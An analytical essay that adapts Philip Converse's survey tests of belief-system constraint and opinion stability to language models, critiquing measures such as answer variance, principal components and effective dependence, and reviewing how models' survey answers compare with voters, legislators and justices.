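# Constraint, stability and nonattitudes in the opinions of language models

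## What Converse found about citizens, and why his tests are applied to models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text to reply to what users type, including questions about politics. When asked whether taxes should rise or whether abortion should be legal, a model will often give an answer, and more often if the question supplies options. The answer alone does not show whether the model has an opinion. The model might take the same position tomorrow, and one that fits its answers on welfare and gun control, or its answer might have depended on which option came first.

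A single answer from a model may be unreliable. Every model in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) changed its stance at least once under simple paraphrasing, and Mistral reversed its stance in 11 cases. Overall scores can be just as hard to interpret. A model that scores near the centre of a political test may be moderate, but *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) points out that answering at random or in response to the question's format could produce the same score. This matters because people consult these systems while making up their minds, and *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models influence their users' political attitudes.

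Survey researchers met the same difficulty with people long before. In the classic treatment, *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), the University of Michigan political scientist Philip Converse used national surveys from 1956 to 1960 to ask whether ordinary Americans organise their political opinions as politicians and commentators do. Mostly they did not, and on some issues a large part of the public seemed to have no opinion. Washington Monthly's *remembering philip converse* (2015) describes much of modern public opinion research as an extension of his work, and largely of this one chapter.

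### Belief systems and constraint

Converse thought that too many uses had muddied the word "ideology", so he wrote of belief systems instead. A belief system is a set of ideas and attitudes on different matters that are tied together to some degree, and he called this tie constraint. In the sense that matters most for his data, constraint is how well an observer who knows one of a person's attitudes can predict the others. An American of the 1950s who opposed expanding Social Security, the public pension programme, was probably a conservative, and probably also opposed nationalising industries, federal aid to schools and steeply progressive income taxes. The correlation between answers measures constraint, at least as an average over many people.

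Converse gave "constraint" a second sense: how likely it is that a change in one of a person's beliefs will require a change in another. A voter might strongly favour a policy and also like the party that supports it. If the party switches sides, the voter will have to think less of either the policy or the party once they can no longer deny the news. Converse called whichever one they downgrade the less central of the two.

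Logic partly ties the elements of a belief system together. For example, nobody can consistently want higher government spending, lower revenue and a healthier budget balance all at once. But logic constrains only people who consider the elements together, and many do not. American adults who favoured more welfare services tended to be the ones more insistent on cutting taxes. Converse also cited an experiment by the psychologist William McGuire, who scattered the propositions of a few syllogisms through a long student questionnaire without mentioning that they were connected. When the same students answered again a week later, their answers were measurably more consistent, apparently just because they had met the propositions close together in time.

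Most political beliefs have no such strict connection, and Converse attributed the links between them to psychological constraint. A general premise about human nature or social justice, such as his example of the survival of the fittest, can connect many specific attitudes. People who know the whole system experience its parts as following from one another, though they need not. The Shakers, an American religious sect, prized labour-saving inventions and built a prototype of the washing machine. A visitor who knew the Amish might have expected them to abhor machinery, because they practised celibacy, plain dress and communal ownership and kept out of politics.

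Converse thought the strongest source of constraint was social. People in the same position in society share interests and information, so their attitudes cluster. Very few people construct a wide-ranging belief system themselves. Everyone else receives beliefs in ready-made packages and comes to see each package as a natural whole. Converse separated knowing *what goes with what* from knowing *why*, and expected the first to spread much more readily because it is simpler. A person can know that communists are atheists, just as they know that oranges are orange, without knowing why. If constraint depends on this kind of information, it should be high among people who follow politics closely and fall off quickly among those who do not.

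### The evidence from the surveys

In 1956 interviewers asked a national sample what they liked and disliked about the parties and presidential candidates. Converse sorted the respondents into five "levels of conceptualization" by the kind of standard they used in their answers.

| Level | How the respondent judged parties and candidates | Share of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Ideologue | Relied on an abstract dimension, almost always liberal against conservative | 2½% |
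| Near-ideologue | Mentioned such a dimension, but leaned on it little or seemed unsure of its meaning | 9% |
| Group interest | Asked which social groups a party would help or hurt | 42% |
| Nature of the times | Credited or blamed a party for peace, war, prosperity or depression, or cited one narrow policy | 24% |
| No issue content | Spoke of party loyalty, personalities or nothing at all, with no reference to policy | 22½% |

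One man at the group-interest level called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood for the working man against the rich, and he was a working man. Yet he also felt strongly that the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. His beliefs about these groups fit together, but they did not extend beyond them. When interviewers returned to the sample in 1960 and asked directly what "liberal" and "conservative" meant, 37 percent could give no meaning and about 17 percent gave an explanation that Converse counted as broad.

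An obvious objection is that all this measures eloquence. People may hold well-organised opinions and lack the vocabulary to describe them. Converse accepted that if the organisation were there, the vocabulary would be trivial, and so he looked for the organisation in the answers themselves. (For a language model the worry runs the other way. It can discuss liberalism fluently on request, so its vocabulary is poor evidence of how its own positions hang together. "Ideologue", said of a model, had better mean a respondent whose positions follow from, or line up with, one general outlook, whatever words it uses.)

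For the test, Converse compared the 1958 public with that year's candidates for Congress on seven issues, from job guarantees and school aid to military aid abroad. He computed the association between every pair of issues and averaged the results. An association of 0 means that one answer doesn't help predict the other, and 1 means that it predicts the other perfectly.

| Average association | Candidates | Public |
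|---|---|---|
| Between two domestic issues | .53 | .23 |
| Between a domestic and a foreign issue | .25 | .11 |
| Between two foreign issues | .37 | .23 |
| Between an issue and party preference | .39 | .11 |

Candidates' views on domestic questions predicted their views on foreign policy slightly better than citizens' views on one domestic question predicted their views on another. Citizens' views were also almost unrelated to their party, which is perhaps more striking given how much of American politics was organized around the two parties.

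One weakness of the comparison is that the two groups answered different questions. Members of the public responded to the statement that the government in Washington ought to see to it that everybody who wants work can find a job. Candidates had to choose between federal programmes such as public works and leaving the problem to private industry or to state and local government. The candidates' version spells out the ideological choice, which may explain some of the gap in constraint. In *Nonattitudes*, a review of the dispute that followed, Smith (1981) also noted that the elite questions were often notably different.

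Measured constraint also depends on which issues the questions cover. On two questions about the treatment of Black Americans, one on school desegregation and one on jobs and housing, the public's answers correlated at .57, far higher than any other pair in the public's results. The nearest equivalent among candidates was .31. Converse had predicted this kind of reversal. Most citizens answered both questions according to how they felt about a visible group, whereas some candidates were thinking about federal power over schools. A different set of questions can therefore change which respondents appear more constrained.

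Correlations across a population can also miss coherent belief systems. If each citizen combined issues in a consistent way that nobody else shared, the pooled correlations would be close to zero. People with such private systems should at least give steady answers over time, so Converse checked whether they did, using surveys in which the same people answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960.

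Citizens' answers were unstable. On a typical issue, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, when coin-flipping would have produced 10. Smith gives the correlations over two years as .3 to .5. The question about leaving power and housing to private business had a correlation of only .24 between 1956 and 1958. Party loyalty was far more stable than a position on any issue. Converse supposed that 18 congressmen in 20 would have held their position, but he had no repeated interviews with politicians and inferred this from roll-call votes.

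Answers from 1956 also predicted those of 1960 about as well as answers from 1958 did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the more recent answers should have predicted better. Converse took this as a sign that little true change was going on, and proposed that the public divides into people with fixed opinions and people who answer at random. He found some support in respondents who had brought up an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview, whose answers on that issue were much steadier, approaching the stability of party loyalty.

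Low stability lowers constraint, because an answer that varies at random from one interview to the next cannot reliably predict other answers. But stable opinions are not necessarily constrained, since a person can hold ten firm opinions that have no bearing on each other.

A nonattitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the matter. Converse thought that people give such answers to hide their ignorance or to please the interviewer. Smith reports that analysts read the panel as showing that up to 80 percent of the public had no real position on a question. The political scientist Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that the instability came mainly from the questions, and the dispute has not been fully resolved.

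### Citizens since Converse

The American public has changed since 1956, so today's models should also be compared with more recent respondents. In *The Changing Nature of Mass Belief Systems*, Wattenberg (2019) coded the same kind of open-ended interviews for recent elections. In 2016, 29 percent of respondents used overarching ideas such as liberalism or the scope of government, compared with 11½ percent in Converse's top two levels. Another 9 percent fell into a category Wattenberg added, "policy wonks", who name at least three distinct policy stands without a general concept uniting them. He coded the recent transcripts himself, while other scholars coded the earlier ones, so differences between coders could explain part of the rise, though hardly all of it.

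People can talk more ideologically without their opinions becoming more constrained. In *Partisans without Constraint*, Baldassarri and Gelman (2008) used American election surveys from 1972 to 2004 to measure how strongly issue positions correlated with party and with one another. The correlation with party grew substantially, but the correlations between issues stayed low and barely changed, except among wealthier and politically sophisticated voters, whose beliefs became more coherent. Their explanation is that the parties moved apart and voters sorted themselves accordingly, while keeping much the same mixture of views.

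Not everyone has accepted Converse's use of a single standard, either. *Measuring Belief Dynamics on Twitter* (2022) notes that his result has held up in many later analyses, but that the public may contain several belief systems rather than the one he looked for. If one group of citizens combines support for free markets with strict morals and another combines it with permissive morals, each group is constrained, but the correlation vanishes when the groups are pooled. Converse's evidence that answers were unstable suggests this is not a full explanation, since members of either group should answer the same way twice. According to *A Political Spectrograph* (2025), other researchers separate the label people choose from the policies they want. Americans are more liberal in their policy views than in the labels they choose.

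### What a model's answer is

To carry these tests over to language models, one has to know a little about where a model's answer comes from. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For every candidate *i* for the next token it computes a score *z*, and the scores become probabilities through the formula

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

in which *T*, the temperature, is a number that sets how random the choice will be. The program then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. Suppose that only "agree" and "disagree" are possible and that "agree" scores one point higher. At a temperature of 1 the model will agree about 73 times in 100. At 0.5 it will agree 88 times, at 2 only 62, and close to zero practically always, although the scores have not moved at all. Anyone who controls the temperature can therefore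 make a model look as steady as a congressman, and a constant answer at temperature zero is weak evidence of a firm position.

Converse saw one answer per person per interview and had to guess at what lay behind it. A researcher can put the same question to a model a thousand times, in fresh conversations with no memory of each other, and estimate the whole distribution of its answers. This tests stability in its simplest form, which is whether the answer stays the same when the same question is asked again. Rewording consistency is a separate property: whether the answer stays the same when the question's words or format change but its meaning does not. The 1956–60 interviews repeated their questions and so did not test rewording consistency, but it is a large part of the problem with models. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) collects studies in which a model's measured position changed with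 paraphrasing, the answer format, the order of the labels, the identity of the user and the version of the model.

Answers also depend on the kind of model. A base model has learned only to continue text. Given a question about abortion, it may produce an answer, a second question as if in a questionnaire, or the next angry post in an online argument, and the position it expresses will depend on what sort of document the prompt resembles. Developers usually train such a model further, on sample conversations and ratings of its replies, to respond to users as an assistant. The result is an instruction-tuned model, the kind most people use. This further training can change which positions the model expresses and how consistently, and it can teach the model to decline political questions or set out both sides.

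Finally, researchers can prompt a model to answer as itself or as somebody else. A description such as "a 58-year-old farmer in Iowa who votes Republican" is a persona, and a model given one writes what it predicts that person would say. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) describes a fast-growing body of work that uses personas in place of survey respondents, either to try out questionnaires or to estimate what a population thinks. The results increasingly inform decisions. These simulated citizens are less varied than real ones. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), the most popular option on a question drew on average about 30 percent of human answers, compared with about 46 percent of the answers from each of two models.

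Researchers have begun to use Converse's ideas to interpret results of this kind. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) had models predict individual survey answers. They did best, with over 60 percent correct, on matters closely tied to party, such as judgements of party competence and government performance, and the study interprets this pattern as constraint. That interpretation is plausible, but the models were given each respondent's party, so the result is better evidence of how well party predicts an opinion than of how well one opinion predicts another. Baldassarri and Gelman drew the same distinction for voters.

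*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, reports that most research on the attitudes of models concerns politics and borrows its questionnaires from political science and social psychology. A questionnaire records only what a respondent expresses, so a model's "opinion" here means a pattern of expressed positions, with no claim about whether the model believes them. Converse's tests suit this usage because they also work from patterns in answers.

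Converse's tests raise questions about models that a single answer about taxes cannot settle. Do a model's positions predict one another, as the congressional candidates' did, or are they as loosely connected as the public's? Does this change when the model answers as a citizen instead of for itself, and what might connect its positions in either case? If rewording a question changes the model's answer, did the model have no opinion to begin with, or was the question bad?

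## How constraint can be measured in a language model

A correlation between opinions can only be calculated across respondents who differ. Converse could report that opinions on school aid were correlated with opinions on job guarantees because some people favoured both, some neither and some only one. A language model that answers the same two questions gives only one pair of answers, which is not enough to calculate a correlation.

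Converse defined constraint for an individual but measured it only as an average over many people. Repeating the measurement on a language model therefore requires many respondents. Researchers can use many different models, have one model play many personas, or collect many answers from one model by repeating or varying the prompt. The same correlation would mean something different in each case.

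### Where the respondents come from

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* put 46 questions from an American election survey to 41 models, which could be treated as a small sample of survey respondents. If the models that favour stricter gun laws also tend to favour higher taxes, then knowing a new model's answer on guns helps to predict its answer on taxes. This is close to Converse's idea, but it describes differences between models, which may not reflect connections between opinions within any one model. For example, if half the sample are base models near the political centre and half are instruction-tuned models further left, every pair of issues will correlate, even if no single model connects guns to taxes. Conversely, if all the models favour stricter gun laws, their answers on guns do not vary and so have no correlation with anything, even if each model's position follows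 firmly from a general outlook. Models are also less independent than survey respondents, since several may come from one company or share a base model.

A single model can simulate a whole public by answering survey questions as many different personas. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real survey respondents and drew one answer per question for each respondent. Correlations between these answers are evidence that the model has learned which opinions people tend to hold together or, in Converse's terms, what goes with what. They reveal little about the positions the model takes when it answers without a persona.

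The way the questions reach the model also matters, perhaps more than one would expect. If every question goes into a fresh conversation, a persona's answers on guns and taxes are independent draws once the persona is fixed. Any correlation across the public must then come from the persona descriptions:

Cov(x_j, x_k) = Cov(E[x_j | persona], E[x_k | persona])

Here *x_j* and *x_k* are the answers to two questions, and the expression on the right is the covariance, across personas, of each persona's average answers. A model that receives all the questions at once can also match its later answers to its earlier ones. Bang and colleagues had to give one of their three models, GPT-6.1-Sol, all the questions at once because its interface gave no answer probabilities. Its correlations were the highest, but the model, the procedure or both may explain the difference.

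Asking one model the same questions repeatedly, without personas, comes closest to studying a single respondent. But if the prompt never changes and each question has its own conversation, the answers are independent draws. The expected correlation between questions is then zero for any model, so finding no correlation is not evidence about constraint. A researcher can instead ask all the questions in one conversation, and repeat this many times, to see whether runs that happen to begin with conservative answers continue with them. Another option is to vary the prompt and see whether the wordings that change the model's answers on guns also change its answers on taxes. Such a pattern could reflect an outlook, or only response bias if some wordings make the model say yes to everything.

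None of these populations can substitute for another. When *Answering the persona, not the person* generated answers for the same persona repeatedly, the variation between runs was only 12 percent of the variation that the profile leaves unexplained among real people, so repeated runs of one persona do not reproduce the differences among people who share its profile.

The difference matters for people as well. Brandt and Morgan (2021), in *Between-person methods provide limited insight about within-person belief systems*, used Dutch and American surveys that followed the same people for between six months and ten years. Correlations between people were larger than correlations within a person over time, and some had the opposite sign. Correlations from ordinary one-off surveys resembled the between-person ones. Grossmann, introducing an interview with Brandt in *How we connect our political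 beliefs*, gives the example that Americans who are pro-choice on abortion also tend to oppose the death penalty. It does not follow that changing one of these beliefs would change the other. So even a perfectly accurate correlation matrix for a human public would be a weak guide to how one person's opinions are organised, and the same caution applies to a model's simulated public.

### Measures for a population

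The simplest summary is the average size of the correlations between issues. For *k* issues there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, and

mean absolute correlation = Σ |r_ij| / [k(k − 1)/2], summed over all pairs

If the correlations among three issues are .5, −.3 and .1, their mean absolute correlation is .3. The signs are ignored because they depend on how the researcher coded the answers. Converse also compared absolute values, though he warned that such averages have little statistical meaning and only give a rough sense of the full table. He noted that squaring them would sharpen the contrast between candidates and the public on domestic issues, from .53 against .23 to .28 against .05.

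Once the coding is fixed, ignoring the signs of the correlations loses information. In 1958, candidates who favoured school aid also tended to favour involvement abroad, as newspaper readers would have expected, but among the public the two opinions had a slightly negative correlation. An average that ignores signs could therefore be high even if people combined opinions in ways no politician would recognise.

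Measured constraint also depends on which questions are paired. Answers to two questions about climate policy will correlate for almost anyone, so Bang and colleagues report a separate average for pairs from different domains, such as climate policy and veterans' health care. Baldassarri and Gelman likewise separated correlations between issues from correlations between issues and party.

Chance can raise or lower the average correlation between issues. If 41 respondents all answer at random, pairs of issues will correlate at about .13 in absolute value, compared with .03 for a thousand respondents. This is a problem for studies that use models as respondents, because a few dozen models is a large sample in this field. When there is real constraint, random answering pulls the correlations toward zero. If two opinions correlate at .6 but half of the variance in each set of answers is random,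 the observed correlation will be .6 × √(.5 × .5) = .3. Raising the temperature makes answers more random, so it can make an over-constrained simulated public look more human without improving the simulated individuals. Bang and colleagues therefore compare methods at equal reliability.

A second measure looks for one dimension behind all the answers. A principal component is a weighted sum of the answers, and the first principal component is the weighted sum that varies most across respondents. Its share of the total variance is high when one dimension, such as left against right, can reproduce most of the differences between them. If all *k* issues correlate equally, at *r*, the share is

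(1 + (k − 1)r) / k = r + (1 − r)/k

Ten issues that all correlate at .2 give a share of 28 percent, and ten that correlate at .5 give 55 percent. Ten unrelated issues still give 10 percent, because the component has to explain at least one issue's worth of variance. The second form of the expression shows that the share always exceeds *r*, by an amount that shrinks as issues are added. *Correlation matrix of equi-correlated normal population* (Akama, 2022) proves the corresponding result for samples from a normal population, where the share converges to the common correlation as the numbers of issues and respondents both increase.

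Shares from questionnaires of different lengths are therefore not directly comparable. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, the first component accounted for 32 percent of the variation across 46 questions. If every pair of questions were equally correlated, *r* would be about .30, and the same *r* on a ten-question survey would give a share of 37 percent.

Peña and Rodríguez (2003), in *Descriptive measures of multivariate scatter and linear dependence*, proposed a measure called effective dependence for comparing groups with different numbers of variables. It uses the determinant of the correlation matrix, written |R|:

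effective dependence = 1 − |R|^(1/k)

Tulane University's *The Inverted Correlation Matrix* explains the determinant as a volume. Each respondent is a point whose coordinates are their standardised answers. If the answers are uncorrelated, the cloud of points is a sphere with a volume of 1. Correlation flattens it into an ellipsoid with a smaller volume. For two issues the determinant is 1 − *r*², so a correlation of .6 gives a determinant of .64. The effective dependence is 1 minus the square root of .64, which is .2. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, use effective dependence and the first component's share to compare simulated publics with a real one. They start from polychoric correlations, which treat each answer on an ordered scale as a coarse reading of a continuous opinion.

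*Answering the persona, not the person* instead uses the participation ratio to count effective dimensions. For standardised answers, the ratio equals *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*q*), where *k* is the number of issues and *q* is the average squared correlation between them. It ranges from 1 when the issues are perfectly correlated to *k* when they are uncorrelated.

These measures can disagree badly. The following values are for four invented publics, each answering ten questions.

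| Correlations among the ten issues | Mean absolute correlation | First component's share | Effective dependence | Effective dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair at .2 | .20 | 28% | .09 | 7.4 |
| Every pair at .5 | .50 | 55% | .36 | 3.1 |
| Two sets of five, .5 within each and 0 between them | .22 | 30% | .28 | 5.0 |
| One pair at .99, all others at 0 | .02 | 20% | .32 | 8.4 |

The mean correlation and the first component barely distinguish a public with one loose outlook from a public with two tight ones, say on economics and on morals. Effective dependence separates them easily. But it is higher still in the last public, where the only structure is that two questions are almost the same. No single number is enough, so the correlation matrix is worth printing too.

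Effective dependence also fails when there are fewer respondents than questions. With 41 models and 46 questions, the determinant is always zero, so the measure equals its maximum of 1 even if every model answered at random.

### Placing a model on a scale fitted to people

Another approach avoids the need for a population of models by borrowing a human one. The researcher fits a scale to the answers or votes of many people and then finds where a model would fall on it. O'Hagan and Schein (2024), in *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, describe the classic version for the US Congress, which gives legislators and bills positions in the same space and relates each vote to the distance between them. Surveys more often use an item-response model. In its common two-parameter form,

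P(conservative answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where *θ* is the respondent's position on the scale, *b* is the position at which the answer is a coin-flip, and *a* is how sharply the question separates people on either side of that point. For a respondent one unit to the right of *b*, the probability is .73 when *a* is 1 and .88 when *a* is 2. When *a* is 0 it is .5 for everyone, and the question has nothing to do with the scale. Constraint therefore appears in the *a* values, which describe the population used to fit the scale. Placing one more respondent on it assumes that their opinions are tied together in the same way.

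The position comes with a standard error, which is tempting to read as a measure of inconsistency. Leaving aside any prior information about the respondent, it is approximately

SE = 1 / √(Σ a²P(1 − P)), summed over the questions

With ten questions that each have *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0, a respondent at 0 has a standard error of .42, and one at 2 has a standard error of .99. The respondent at 2 gives conservative answers to almost every question, so the questions cannot be used to measure exactly how conservative that respondent is. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* inverts the standard error so that higher values are meant to indicate inconsistency, and the median voter scores 5.6 against about 4.5 for strong partisans. It acknowledges that the questions are most informative in the middle of the scale, but this means the measure largely reflects how close a respondent is to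 the middle.

In this model, respondents who answer the same questions and have the same total of *a* values on their conservative answers receive the same position and standard error, whichever questions they answered conservatively. Suppose *a* is 1 for two questions, one located at −1, which most people answer conservatively, and one at 1, which few do. Someone at 0 is over seven times as likely to give a conservative answer only to the first as only to the second, yet the two patterns produce identical estimates. A respondent who answers each question by flipping a coin will usually get a position near the middle with a small standard error, and so will look like a moderate whose position has been measured well.

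The pattern of answers itself is more informative. Besides correlation, Converse counted how well answers fit a cumulative scale as a measure of constraint. On such a scale, anyone who accepts a demanding position also accepts the milder ones. A model that supports banning handguns but opposes background checks for buyers breaks this order, and a single respondent's answers are enough to reveal the break.

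O'Hagan and Schein report a more general complaint about such methods, that a statistical model's assumptions carry a meaning of their own. The relevant assumption here is that a left–right scale lies behind the answers, but a test of constraint is partly meant to find out whether one does.

### A measure for one respondent

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* also uses a measure that needs only one respondent. It codes each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then takes the variance of the respondent's 46 answers. Low variance is meant to indicate a consistent ideology.

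The formula can be simplified. Let *s* be the share of answers on the respondent's majority side. The average answer is then 2*s* − 1 in absolute value. Every answer squared is 1, and the variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so

variance = 1 − (2s − 1)² = 4s(1 − s)

The variance is 0 for a respondent whose answers are all on one side, .36 when 90 percent are, .64 when 80 percent are, and 1 at an even split. The median voter's variance of .79 corresponds to about 73 percent of answers on one side, and the models' average of .60 to about 82 percent. The variance depends only on how one-sided the answers are, so reporting the percentage would have given readers the same information more plainly.

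A model's answers can be one-sided without following from a principle. Suppose one model always favours whoever it takes to be the most vulnerable party in a dispute. This leads it to the liberal answer on 80 percent of the questions and the conservative answer on the rest, perhaps where the vulnerable party is a victim of crime. A second model picks each answer at random, with an 80 percent chance of the liberal option. On average, the two models' variances will be almost the same, though only the first follows a principle. A third model might say "support" to everything. If support is the liberal answer on 37 of the 46 questions, its variance is .63, and response bias alone would make it look like a committed partisan.

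The measure is also misleading when variance is high. A strict libertarian might give conservative answers on every economic question and liberal answers on every moral one. If the questionnaire has equal numbers of each, the variance is 1, the highest possible. Somebody who answers 46 questions by flipping a coin has a variance of .98 on average. The measure therefore scores the libertarian, whose views follow from a principle, as slightly less consistent than the coin-flipper.

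One-sidedness and correlation are related only in a population that contains both sides. Suppose half the respondents give the liberal answer 80 percent of the time, half give the conservative answer 80 percent of the time, and each answer is otherwise random. Any two issues will correlate at (2 × .8 − 1)² = .36, although only the lean connects them. If everyone gives the liberal answer 80 percent of the time, the correlation is zero, but the expected variance within each respondent's answers is the same. A set of models that all lean left to the same degree could thus look like a party caucus when measured by one-sidedness and like Converse's public when measured by correlation. Both results would be correct, because correlation depends on differences between models and one-sidedness does not.

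### Predicting an answer not yet seen

Converse's definition suggests a better test, because it is about prediction. A researcher could collect a model's answers, hide some of them, and try to predict the hidden ones from the rest. The benchmark should be somebody who knows only which way the model leans and always guesses that side. Such a guesser is right a share *s* of the time, so the useful quantity is the proportion of the guesser's errors that a better rule removes:

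gain = (accuracy − s) / (1 − s)

If a model gives liberal answers 80 percent of the time, a rule that predicts 90 percent of its answers has a gain of .5. For the model whose answers favour the vulnerable, a rule based on that principle could have a gain close to 1, because it would also predict the conservative exceptions. For the model with a random 80 percent lean, no rule will beat the guesser except by luck. Gain distinguishes the libertarian from the coin-flipper just as clearly, since a rule about economics and morals predicts nearly all of the libertarian's answers and only half of the coin-flipper's.

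The rule has to be fixed before anyone looks at the hidden answers, because a resourceful reader who sees nine exceptions among 46 answers will always find some principle that fits. A rule estimated from voters tests whether the model combines opinions as voters do, so a model with a coherent but unusual outlook, like a Shaker's, would fail. A rule derived from a stated principle avoids this problem, but somebody has to think of the right principle.

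*Beyond Demographics* comes close to this design with role-playing models. It used a human survey to estimate a network of beliefs on 18 topics, assigned a model an opinion on one topic, and compared the opinions the model then expressed on the other topics with the human data. Because the starting opinion was assigned, this again tests the model's knowledge of which opinions people tend to hold together. A test of the model's own belief system would have to start from an opinion it expresses without instruction, and should ask the other questions in separate conversations. In a single conversation, the model could fit its later answers to its earlier ones, much as McGuire's students became more consistent after meeting related propositions together.

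A successful prediction shows only which positions occur together. Converse also used constraint in a second sense, in which a change in one opinion leads to changes in related ones. Coppock and Green (2020), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, show that opinions can be correlated without changing together. In their survey experiments, people received information relevant to one issue and then answered questions about others. Opinions on the target issue changed with little or no effect on related ones, even among politically elite respondents whose opinions were highly correlated to begin with.

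Language models suit this kind of experiment because a researcher can ask the same model the same question with and without an argument about taxes, which is impossible with a person. If the argument changes only the model's answers on taxes, no wider outlook has spread the change to other issues. A change on guns as well would be harder to interpret, and Coppock and Green draw no firm conclusion from such a result because the information may have affected both opinions directly. This is a serious possibility with a language model, since a conservative argument about taxes makes the conversation resemble conservative writing, which may be enough to make a conservative answer on guns more likely.

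## Whether models answer like ideologues

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* compares models with American voters, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices. On survey questions, the models are about as one-sided as loyal party voters. On bills and court cases, they look much less committed, though part of the difference comes from how the researchers scored the votes.

The researchers tested 43 models, not all of which appear in every comparison. They told each model to pretend to be a US voter, a member of the House of Representatives or a Supreme Court justice, without giving it a party or a background. The results therefore describe how a model answers in a role, and the researchers make no claim about what it believes. (Most models gave broadly similar survey answers when the prompt left out the pretence.)

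### The survey questions

The 46 survey questions came from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, which surveyed 60,000 Americans on subjects such as abortion, policing and government spending. Models usually had to answer "support" or "oppose". On a left–right scale built from the first principal component, strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2. All 41 models in this comparison had negative scores. The most conservative models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat. The most liberal, including GPT-4o, were well to the left of the average strong Democrat.

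The researchers used the variance of a model's answers to measure their consistency, because the model's place on this scale does not show it. The formula 4*s*(1 − *s*) converts each variance back into a number of answers on the majority side.

| Respondents | Variance | Answers on the majority side, out of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Average model | .60 | 37.5 |
| Average strong partisan | .61 | 37.4 |
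| Average weak partisan | .75 | 34.5 |
| Median voter | .79 | 33.5 |

These numbers are approximate, because averaging variances is not quite the same as averaging answers, but the differences are still small. The average model gave 37 or 38 of its 46 answers on one side, practically the same as a strong partisan. The median voter, whom the study counts as highly inconsistent, gave 33 or 34, only about four fewer than the model.

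Strong partisans are an undemanding standard, since they answer against their usual side on eight or nine of the 46 questions. Few voters are among the study's most consistent respondents, whose variance is below .3, which requires at least 43 answers on one side. If an ideologue is someone whose positions line up with a single outlook, the average model is closer to a loyal party voter than to an ideologue.

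These numbers do not fit the study's summary. On the survey, every model was on the Democratic side, and the average model was as consistent as a strong partisan, as the results section points out. Yet the abstract describes the models' overall position as moderate, the net result of offsetting partisan positions, "much like moderate voters", and the introduction says that most models are about as inconsistent as the median voter. "Moderate" better describes the models' votes on bills, where most fell between the two parties. The summary seems to combine the models' position on those bills with a claim about consistency that their survey answers contradict.

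### Positions on separate issues

The researchers also scored each model on each issue, on a scale where the average strong Democrat is 0 and the average strong Republican is 1. Across issues, the median voter scores about .30. These are the 2022 scores for four of the models.

| Issue | Median voter | GPT-4o | Mistral Large | Claude 4.6 Sonnet | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | .39 | −.21 | −.21 | −.21 | −.21 |
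| Gun control | .33 | −.02 | .06 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Immigration | .44 | .00 | −.46 | .50 | .50 |
| Abortion | .26 | −.34 | −.34 | .70 | −.34 |
| Climate | .14 | −.26 | −.26 | .37 | −.02 |
| Police | .43 | −.52 | .84 | .44 | −.18 |
| Government spending | .25 | −.24 | −.05 | −.24 | −.24 |
| Executive orders | .17 | −.15 | .11 | .11 | .11 |

GPT-4o comes closest to a consistent partisan. Mistral Large is similar except on policing, where it is near the average strong Republican. Across all models and issues in the 2022 and 2024 surveys, roughly half the positions were to the left of the average strong Democrat and only about 3 percent were to the right of the average strong Republican. In 2022, 12 positions were to the right of the average strong Republican, five of them on gun control. They belonged to 10 of the 39 models scored, and each of those 10 was also to the left of the average strong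 Democrat on some other issue. About a quarter of the models therefore held strong positions in opposite directions.

Giving only liberal answers on an issue is enough to put anyone to the left of the average strong Democrat, because some strong Democrats give conservative answers, which pulls their average toward the centre. On health care, 32 of the 39 models had exactly the same score, −.21, presumably because they gave the same answers to all four questions.

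The scores are also coarse. There were four immigration questions, and 33 of the 39 models scored exactly 0, .50 or .94. One different answer apparently moves a model halfway from the typical strong Democrat to the typical strong Republican, so a model that looks Republican on immigration may differ from one that looks Democratic by only two answers.

If these profiles reflected settled positions, they should reappear with other questions on the same issues, and some did. On the 2024 survey, which combined guns with policing, Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored .99 and Grok 4 scored 1.36. But Claude's abortion score fell from .70 to −.21, and Falcon 3's fell from 1.23 to .50. Claude's and Grok's conservative positions on guns look like a real feature of these models, whereas the conservative positions on abortion may have depended on the particular questions in the 2022 survey.

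Models also took sides less often when they could write freely. The researchers gave five other models political questions that people had asked older versions of ChatGPT, and had three language models judge the replies to 883 of those questions. The judges classed between 64 and 81 percent of each model's replies as neutral, though they agreed with one another only modestly. Having to choose between "support" and "oppose" probably makes a model look more partisan than it does in ordinary use.

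Grok 4.1 Fast had the most mixed record in this test, with 13 percent of its replies classed as conservative and 20 percent as liberal. The study compares this mix to the offsetting positions it found on surveys. But roughly a third of the conservative replies were to alternate-history prompts about the Nazis, and such replies are poor evidence of a view on policy.

### Bills and court cases

To compare the models with Congress, the researchers had them vote on 1,221 bills and resolutions that had come to a floor vote since 2007. Their votes spread them across nearly the whole range between the parties. The models also decided 1,749 Supreme Court cases from 2006 to 2026, usually by choosing "Side A", "Side B" or "Neither". In these decisions, all the models that the researchers plotted were to the left of the moderate conservatives, Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kennedy.

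The researchers again calculated variances, this time from how often a respondent voted with a party's majority. The same conversion as before gives the percentages.

| | Median variance | Share of votes on the more common side |
|---|---|---|
| Members of Congress | .19 | 95% |
| Models, on bills | .66 | 79% |
| Justices | .30 | 92% |
| Models, on cases | .99 | 55% |

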